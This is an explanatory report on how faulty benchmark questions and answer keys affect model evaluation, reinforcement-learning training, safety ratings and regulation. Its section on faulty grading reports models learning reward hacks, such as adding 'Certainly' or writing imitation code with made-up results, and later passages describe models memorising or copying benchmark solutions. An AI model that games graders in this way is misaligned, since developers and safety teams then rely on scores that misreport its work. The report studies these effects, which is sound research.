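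As with the nursing exams, a fair comparison therefore requires deleting the same number of questions at random. Suppose deleting 50 flagged questions from a benchmark of 1,000 raises the correlation with real outcomes from 0.80 to 0.82. The researchers put those questions back, delete 50 random unflagged ones and recalculate the correlation. They repeat this 1,000 times. If the correlation reaches 0.82 in only 20 of the 1,000 trials, luck is an unlikely explanation for the improvement. If it does so in 300, the flagged questions may be no worse than any others.

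The random control questions are hard to match to the flagged ones by difficulty. Flagged questions are often ones that most models get wrong, so a researcher might choose unflagged questions with the same pass rate. But a wrong answer key can make an easy question look hard, while the unflagged questions may really be hard, and deleting those would remove the questions that best separate the top models. It is safer to run the control twice, once with matched pass rates and once with questions drawn at random within each topic.

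The result also depends on whether researchers delete every flagged question or only those that experts have confirmed as faulty. Even in the benchmark where Truong and colleagues' flags were most precise, 8 of the 50 flagged questions had no confirmed fault. Researchers would delete all 50 to test the flagging method, but only the 42 with confirmed faults to test the effect of the faults. In either case, they should flag questions using data from one group of models and test the predictions on a different group. Otherwise the flags may partly reflect quirks of the models used to evaluate them.

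### Training on original and corrected questions

Faulty questions can also do harm if developers train models on them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. GRPO, a common version of this method, compares the attempts at each question with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

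Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model tries GSM8K's carnival question eight times. Seven times it gets the correct total of 2,180, and once it makes the same mistake as the key's author and gets 2,280. Under the faulty key, the wrong answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each right answer has −0.38, so training pushes the model towards the mistake. If all eight attempts are right, they all get zero reward and the model learns nothing from the question. A wrong key therefore does the most damage when a model makes the matching mistake some of the time.

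Researchers can measure the effects of flawed questions by training one copy of a model on the original questions and another on corrected versions, then testing both on sound questions that neither has seen. Zhu and Kang (2026) did this with BIRD, a dataset of plain-English questions that models must turn into database queries, in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They took 600 training questions and corrected the 372 that had errors. They then trained five models on each version and tested them on 498 questions whose answers others had checked and corrected. The models trained on the original version were 5.7 to 12.1 percent less accurate.

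Both versions contain the same 600 questions, so comparing them directly measures the harm from the errors. But 62 percent of the original questions were faulty, far more than reviewers have found in most benchmarks. In a separate experiment with math problems, Zhu and Kang found that accuracy fell by only 1.5 percent when 10 percent of the training answers were wrong, and by 9.8 percent when all of them were wrong.

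Earlier experiments had suggested that models could learn math almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the supposedly wrong answers in one of those datasets and found that at least 16 percent were correct. After they removed the correct answers, a model trained on the rest did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. Researchers who train models on wrong answers therefore need to check the answers first.

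Faulty software tests had a smaller effect in an experiment reported in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers audited SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training models. AI agents wrote alternative fixes for suspicious tasks, and the researchers counted a test as faulty only if it rejected a reasonable fix when run. One task asks for a warning about an outdated feature without specifying the wording, but its test accepts only the exact sentence from the official fix. In one set of eight attempts, all eight added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that sentence earned a reward. Training on this task therefore rewards a model for guessing or remembering the official wording.

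The researchers then trained a model on either 512 original tasks, 142 of which had faulty tests, or 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, with three training runs for each set. The audited tasks led to scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on the revised version of SWE-Bench Pro. Each audited run had a larger average gain across the two benchmarks than any original run, which would happen by chance one time in 20. Only 42 of the audited tasks had corrected instructions, so the result mostly shows the effect of replacing faulty tasks with sound ones.

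Developers often drop the tasks that a model never solves, but this didn't help with the faulty tasks here. Of the 142 faulty tasks, the model never solved 57, and these did almost no harm because a model learns nothing when every attempt gets the same reward. The filter left in the other 85, which the model solved some of the time. They supplied about a fifth of the sets of attempts that the model could learn from.

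### When faulty grading does little harm

Some experiments have found that models can tolerate a lot of bad grading. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on short Python problems and sometimes swapped passes and failures in all of a question's test results. When they did this 20 percent of the time, performance stayed within one point of normal, though the confidence interval ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

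The reason is that a reversal flips the sign of every advantage. If reversals happen with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − 2p) × the correct advantage

When 20 percent of the results are reversed, 60 percent of the correct signal remains, and its direction is still right. But Plesner and colleagues decided at random whether to reverse the results each time the model saw a question, so the errors tended to cancel out. A wrong answer key repeats the same error every time, so we can learn little about faulty benchmark questions from this finding.

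Test errors that never change can also be fairly harmless, at least for small models. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on 250 simple Python problems. Some runs used the original tests, about three per problem, which passed the same wrong programs every time. Others used about 105 extra tests per problem. After 400 training steps, the models trained with the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower on new problems. The upper confidence limit for this loss was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point threshold Zhang had set in advance for a minor loss. Zhang and colleagues also saw no clear improvement in their SWE-Gym experiment when they added tests to catch wrong fixes, although the new tests caught only a quarter of them.

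Accepting wrong answers seems much more dangerous when a model can learn one trick that works on every question. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty graders. One grader accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", so the models learned to add it, and their accuracy levelled off too early. Another accepted any response containing "python", so the models learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. A grader that rejected correct answers in one format only slowed the models down, because they could learn to use a different format.

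The wrong programs in the simple Python experiment looked like honest attempts, and Zhang found no sign that the models had learned a trick of this kind. In SWE-Gym, a model can't avoid an unfair test by changing the format of its answer, because it has to guess details that the instructions leave out. The damage therefore depends heavily on the kind of fault. Egashira and colleagues saw accuracy collapse even when the grader made few mistakes at the start of training, so the share of faulty questions doesn't reliably predict the harm.

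These experiments used training collections or deliberately faulty graders, not the flagged questions of a public benchmark. Developers usually try to keep benchmark questions out of training. A direct test would add a benchmark's flagged questions to an ordinary training set, with the original answers in some runs and corrected answers in others. It would also need more runs than these studies had. If results varied as much between runs as Zhang and colleagues saw on SWE-bench Verified, researchers would need about eight runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2.4-point difference, and about 44 for a one-point difference.

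### A reward model that agreed with wrong labels

Reward models are AI models that score other models' answers, and developers often use them as graders in training. In benchmarks for reward models, the model must choose the better of two or more answers. On these benchmarks, Land and Bikel found that the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78 percent of the labels their method had flagged as wrong, compared with 38 percent for its peers. On factual multiple-choice questions, no reward model agreed with the flagged labels far more often than its peers.

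Land and Bikel's method flagged about 6 percent of the questions in these benchmarks, so a 40-percentage-point increase in the share of flagged labels a model matches would add about 2.4 points to its score.

Land and Bikel suggest two explanations. The model's developers trained it on 40 million pairs of answers from public collections, which may have included some benchmark questions by accident. Or the developers may have fitted the model too closely to the benchmarks, for example by keeping whichever version scored best. The model's responses are consistent with both explanations, and its developers haven't released the training data for this version. If they trained another copy without any questions that overlap with the benchmarks, and its agreement fell to about 38 percent, accidental inclusion would be the better explanation.

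### Calculating the cost of a wrong choice

Researchers can estimate how faulty questions would affect buyers even when nobody has observed what buyers do. In the last section's first example, model A gets 96 percent of the sound questions right and model B gets 95 percent, but faulty keys put B ahead. Suppose a company buys B and uses it for 100,000 tasks, and the one-point gap carries over to that work. B fails 5,000 tasks and A would have failed 4,000, so the faulty questions cause 1,000 extra failures. If A had come out ahead despite the faults, the company would have bought A anyway and the faults would have caused no extra failures.

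Chance also affects which model scores higher. If the benchmark has 1,000 questions and the two models' mistakes are independent, B would beat A about 14 percent of the time with every key corrected and about 71 percent of the time with the faulty keys. The faults therefore raise the chance of buying the worse model by 57 percentage points, which adds an expected 570 failures.

The answer is proportional to the gap between the models in actual use, which is usually the least certain part of the calculation.

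| A's lead over B in actual use | Extra failures if the faults change the choice | Expected extra failures, allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,000 | 1,140 |
| 1 point | 1,000 | 570 |
| 0.5 points | 500 | 285 |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| B is better by 0.5 points | −500 | −285 |

A large performance gap between models can disappear once people use them. In the medical trial, GPT-4o working alone chose the right course of action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3. But people who used either model did about as well as the control group. A buyer who chose Llama 3 over GPT-4o because of a faulty benchmark might have lost very little.

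The calculation gives zero for some published corrections. Gemini 3 Pro came first on Humanity's Last Exam both before and after the revision, so a company that bought the top scorer would have bought the same model either way. The correction could have helped a company choosing between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, because it broke the tie between those models.

The same arithmetic can show whether a review is worth its price. If each failure costs $5, the 570 expected failures cost the company $2,850. Paying an expert $60 an hour to spend ten minutes on each of the 1,000 questions would cost $10,000. The company wouldn't pay for the review on its own, but four companies in the same position would save money by sharing the cost.

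This assumes the company follows the ranking. If there is only a one-in-five chance that it does, the expected harm falls from 570 failures to 114. Calculation can't establish how much real buyers rely on a score.

### Showing people different scores

An experiment could measure whether correcting flagged questions changes which AI systems people choose. Researchers would recruit people who choose AI systems for their organisations and randomly show each of them either the original or the corrected scores. Prices and product descriptions would be the same for both groups. Participants would pick a system, and the researchers would compare the two groups' choices. They shouldn't label the second set of scores "corrected", because the label alone could make people trust those scores more.

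No one seems to have published an experiment of this kind on a corrected benchmark. One reason may be that it needs many participants. If 60 percent of participants choose model B after seeing the original scores and 50 percent after seeing the corrected ones, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the shares were 60 and 40 percent, about 100 in each group would be enough. Recruiting that many software developers online is feasible, but recruiting that many people who buy systems for hospitals is much harder.

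Having many participants doesn't make up for using few models. If all 800 people chose between the same two models, the experiment would give a precise result for that pair but little information about others. The researchers would do better to give different participants different pairs, drawn from several benchmarks, some with close scores and some with scores far apart. They would also need to estimate how well each model performs in real use, since changing people's choices helps only if they end up with better models.

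People may also choose differently when no money is at stake. When leaderboard operators correct a benchmark, they could run a more realistic experiment by showing the new scores to a random half of visitors for the first few weeks and recording which models each group goes on to try. Knowingly showing the other half faulty scores would be hard to justify for a safety or medical benchmark, but easier for a minor correction to a math test.

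Researchers could also study a past correction by comparing how much people used each model before and after the correction was published. Usage would change even without a correction, so they would need a comparison group of models whose rank stayed the same. Suppose use of the models that moved up grows by 12 percent in the following month, while use of the comparison group grows by 9 percent. The estimated effect of the correction is then three percentage points, provided the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

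No before-and-after study of this kind seems to exist either, and the known corrections don't offer good cases to study. The ranking on FrontierMath hardly changed, so buyers had little to react to. DeepSeek-R1 rose a long way on GSM8K, but it had come out only weeks before the revised questions, and its use was growing quickly for other reasons. A better case would be a correction that moved several established models at once, in a month with no new release or price cut.

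## Decisions that rested on faulty questions

No experiments have tested whether faulty questions change decisions, so the evidence comes from interviews and companies' public statements. Practitioners act on scores, and OpenAI has twice changed its advice on coding benchmarks after finding faulty tasks. But decisions about AI systems that would have gone the other way without faulty questions are much harder to find.

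### How practitioners use scores

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The interviewees included a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist.

All of them used scores to compare models, but they differed on whether a better score was enough to act on. In research it often was, and one team lead said that a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. People in product and policy jobs usually wanted more evidence. A software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark.

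Low scores influenced decisions more than high ones did. A poor result could rule out a model, while a good one usually led to more testing. One research engineer called a very bad score a "hammer blow" that could end a project.

The researchers also labelled passages in the transcripts by topic. Ten passages described a decision based directly on a benchmark result, 14 described a decision that the result influenced, and two described a decision that it did not influence. Another 14 passages were about working out what training data a model still needed, and six were about finding the best model for a particular use. These are counts of passages, not people, but they suggest that the group used benchmarks more for building models than for choosing them.

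When a researcher needs to beat the previous record by a fraction of a point, a few wrong answer keys can decide the result. A product team that tries out a model before launch can still notice a misleading score, but only if the model scored well enough to get a trial. If wrong keys lower a good model's score and the team drops it, nobody will discover the mistake. For product decisions, faults that lower scores may therefore do more lasting harm than faults that raise them.

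Some of the people interviewed had noticed bad questions. The software developer had read through MMLU and found "a bunch of totally irrelevant stuff, things that are totally wrong". Several were building their own tests instead. Salesforce also wrote an internal benchmark, for tasks such as finding sales prospects and summarising customer service cases (Fortune, 2025). A private test can fit the company's work much better and is harder for models to memorise. But it can also have wrong answers in its key, and outsiders can't audit it.

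Nineteen interviews can't show how common any of this is. The sample included few people who had rejected benchmarks, and participants may have described their decisions as more careful than they were. The interviews took place in September 2024, before coding agents were widely used. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes heavier reliance on benchmarks in that field, with companies using published scores to decide which tools to buy and adopt. The two accounts could both be right if companies use scores to choose which tools to try, then use the trials to decide which one to buy.

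### OpenAI's changes of advice on coding benchmarks

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers were soon routinely reporting scores on it when they launched models. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI.

OpenAI dropped the benchmark partly because its tests were unfair and partly because models had been trained on the answers. To check what three models had memorized, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt them about each problem over as many as 15 turns. Given a fragment of one problem's description, GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a fix from only the problem's ID number. OpenAI might have dropped the benchmark for this reason alone, so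 the decision can't be attributed entirely to faulty tasks.

OpenAI ran the same memory check on SWE-Bench Pro before recommending it. The check found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. The announcement doesn't mention a comparable audit of Pro's tests and instructions, where the next problem turned up.

On July 8, four and a half months later, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. It called for new benchmarks written by experienced software developers but didn't name a replacement. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, the retraction came out alongside a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

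Other organisations changed benchmarks for different reasons. The Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro because models were approaching the maximum scores on the older benchmarks. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the dashboard as a way to ground discussions of AI safety, so Pro's faults reached people other than software buyers. The ranking service Artificial Analysis dropped Pro before OpenAI did. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

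Companies then began to publish results on different benchmarks. When OpenAI launched its next flagship model in September, the headline results in its *GPT-6 Astra* included Terminal-Bench 4.0 but neither version of SWE-bench. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a benchmark whose grading criteria come from open-source maintainers. A solution gets zero if it fails any criterion the maintainers consider essential. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in which benchmarks buyers trust.

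Replacing a benchmark can change a comparison between models far more than correcting its questions. Claude Opus 5.5 led Grok 4.7 by 7 points on the previous version of FrontierCode and leads by nearly 17 on the new one. But the new version also has larger tasks and stricter grading, so we can't tell from the wider gap how much faulty questions had distorted the earlier one. It is hard to learn anything from the industry's move away from SWE-bench for the same reason. Even if we knew buyers had switched products afterwards, we couldn't tell whether they were responding to fairer tests, harder tasks or newer models.

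### Coding scores and OpenAI's risk ratings

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to track abilities that could cause severe harm and to decide what safeguards a model needs. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI says the benchmarks it tracks inform its deployment and safety decisions. It warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. The audit doesn't give an example of a decision that the broken tasks affected.

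The closest thing to an example is from two years earlier, when the ability to complete software tasks was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for autonomy. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the original SWE-bench was "systematically underestimating" this ability. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified by discarding every problem that any of three reviewers considered seriously flawed, which removed 68.3 percent of the problems reviewed. GPT-4o solved 33.2 percent of the new benchmark, compared with 16 percent of the original.

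Some of the increase could have come from the new benchmark having easier problems. OpenAI checked this by comparing scores among problems of similar difficulty and found that scores had risen there too, so the faults had probably made the original benchmark understate ability. But some of the discarded problems were solvable. If the 500 in the new benchmark are typical of those that passed review, GPT-4o must have solved about 8 percent of the discarded ones to reach 16 percent overall.

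OpenAI doesn't report that the doubled score on SWE-bench, a test of autonomy, changed the risk level of GPT-4o or any other model. SWE-bench was one of several tests used to set that level, and the new score may still have been far below what "Medium" required.

The framework's second version, which OpenAI first applied to o3 and o4-mini, tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and decides whether a model reaches the "High" threshold in each area. These decisions are harder to reconstruct than ones based on a pass mark, because outsiders don't know how much weight the group gave each test.

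The coding benchmarks may have had little direct influence on recent ratings. For GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, OpenAI lists four tests of self-improvement. They include MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions, and PaperBench, in which models try to reproduce research papers. SWE-bench Verified isn't on the list, although the people who assessed GPT-5.2 presumably knew the model's score on it.

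OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, rates all three GPT-5.6 models below High in self-improvement. The day before, OpenAI had withdrawn its support for SWE-Bench Pro. A benchmark full of tasks that reject correct solutions could contribute to a rating that is too low. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have published evidence that Pro affected this rating, or what the rating would have been without the broken tasks.

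Some ratings would stay the same even if many of the questions behind them were faulty. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Correcting a few answer keys would hardly have changed that decision. Faulty questions matter more when a model is just short of a threshold. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High but expected models to reach that threshold in the near future.

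OpenAI's latest format, used in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), separates the evaluations used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments". If auditors later find faults in a test, readers will at least know whether OpenAI used it to assess a threshold. The distinction matters in practice because the two GPT-6.2 models received different ratings. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Astra reached High in self-improvement and Sol did not.

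No system card from 2025 or 2026 seems to describe a risk rating that changed because a benchmark's questions were faulty.

### When a fault makes a model look safer

Whether a fault is dangerous depends on what the test measures. A high score means more risk on a test of hacking or autonomous work, but less risk on a test of safeguards, such as refusing harmful requests. A fault that lowers scores therefore makes a model look safer on the first kind of test and riskier on the second.

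| | Fault lowers the score | Fault raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Test of a dangerous ability** | The model looks less dangerous than it is | The model looks more dangerous than it is |
| **Test of a safeguard** | The safeguard looks weaker than it is | The safeguard looks stronger than it is |

Suppose a developer adds extra safeguards to any model that solves at least 60 percent of a set of hacking tasks, but 30 percent of the tasks have tests that no correct solution can pass. A model that can solve 80 percent of the rest scores 0.7 × 80, or 56 percent, so the developer releases it without the safeguards.

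On a safeguard test, the danger is grading that is too lenient. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests and gives real help with 100 of them. The grader passes any answer that suggests consulting a professional, as AIR-Bench's grader did for one question, and 60 of those 100 answers do. The model's safety score is then 96 percent instead of 90, which is high enough to pass if the developer requires 95 percent for release.

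Errors in the other direction also do harm. A developer who overestimates a model's hacking ability may block legitimate security work, and one who underestimates a safeguard may delay a useful product. These mistakes are usually easier to notice and reverse than the release of a dangerous system.

Reviewers looking for ability that a benchmark has missed can sensibly start with failed attempts, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. On a safeguard test, however, the worst faults cause failures to be scored as passes, so reviewers need to read the responses that the grader accepted.

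Some faults in SWE-Bench Pro could raise a model's score, and others could lower it. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, or to about 587 tasks. But OpenAI's engineers had marked 249 of the tasks as broken, leaving 482. The top model must therefore have passed at least 105 broken tasks, even if it solved all the others. Weak tests were the main fault in about 69 of the broken tasks, so it also passed at least about 36 whose main fault was an unfair test or bad instructions. It may have guessed the hidden requirements, remembered them or copied the solution. Nobody can tell from the total score whether the faults made the model look more or less capable than it was.

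A stable ranking of models is little help when a decision depends on a safety threshold. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes an experiment in which researchers built a new test set for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. A safety threshold works like an exam's pass mark, so an error of 11 points could matter a great deal even if it affected every model equally.

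Koyejo, who also co-wrote the interview study, adds that the two uses put different people at risk. A developer who misreads a score while building a model mostly wastes their own time and money, but when an unsafe model passes a release test, the harm usually falls on people who had no part in the testing.

### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

Regulators have fewer ways than buyers to recover from a misleading score. Koyejo points out that a company can run a pilot before committing to a product, while a regulator often has to either act after the event or rely on standardised evidence in advance.

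In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre expect benchmarks to be fundamental to how the EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models. Article 51 classifies a model with "high-impact capabilities" as posing systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties. Benchmarks are one way to establish those capabilities. Annex XIII also lists benchmarks among the criteria the Commission can use to classify a model this way, alongside the model's size, training data and number of users.

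The law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Wrong answer keys don't affect that count, so they are unlikely to keep the largest models out of the systemic-risk class. They could matter more for a capable model below the limit, because the Commission might overlook it if the errors lowered its scores. The developer of a model above the limit can also argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and misleadingly low scores would help its case.

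For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for measuring them, but it doesn't set a pass mark on any existing benchmark. The wrong answer keys in MMLU therefore have no direct legal effect on these systems. Faults in a benchmark could have such an effect if technical standards or regulators later adopt it.

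The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). An amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

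The high-risk rules therefore can't yet have led to a decision based on a faulty question. The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models for only four months, and there seems to be no public case of a classification that depended on a faulty benchmark.

### Changed benchmarks, but few changed decisions about models

OpenAI's account is good evidence that the audit of SWE-Bench Pro caused the company to change its advice. OpenAI made the decision itself, gave the broken tasks as its reason, and had little to gain from inventing a reason for an embarrassing retraction. But the decision was about which benchmark to use. Showing that faulty questions changed a purchase, a launch or a risk rating also requires the score people relied on, the corrected score, and the rule or judgment they used to make a decision based on the score.

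Each public case lacks some of the evidence needed to show that faulty questions changed a decision. For GPT-4o, OpenAI published scores on both the original and the filtered benchmark, but not the score that would have changed the risk level. For GPT-5.6, it published the rating but not how much SWE-Bench Pro contributed to it. The people Hardy and colleagues interviewed described how scores influenced their decisions, but the study doesn't trace any of those decisions to particular faulty questions.

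Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. This would give buyers and safety teams something close to the corrected score, but they would still have to record how they used the original one.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that faulty questions are harmless. Companies have little reason to announce that they bought the wrong product or rated a model too low. Practitioners who rule out models with low scores also leave little evidence of any mistake, since they never try those models and have no results to compare with those of the model they chose.
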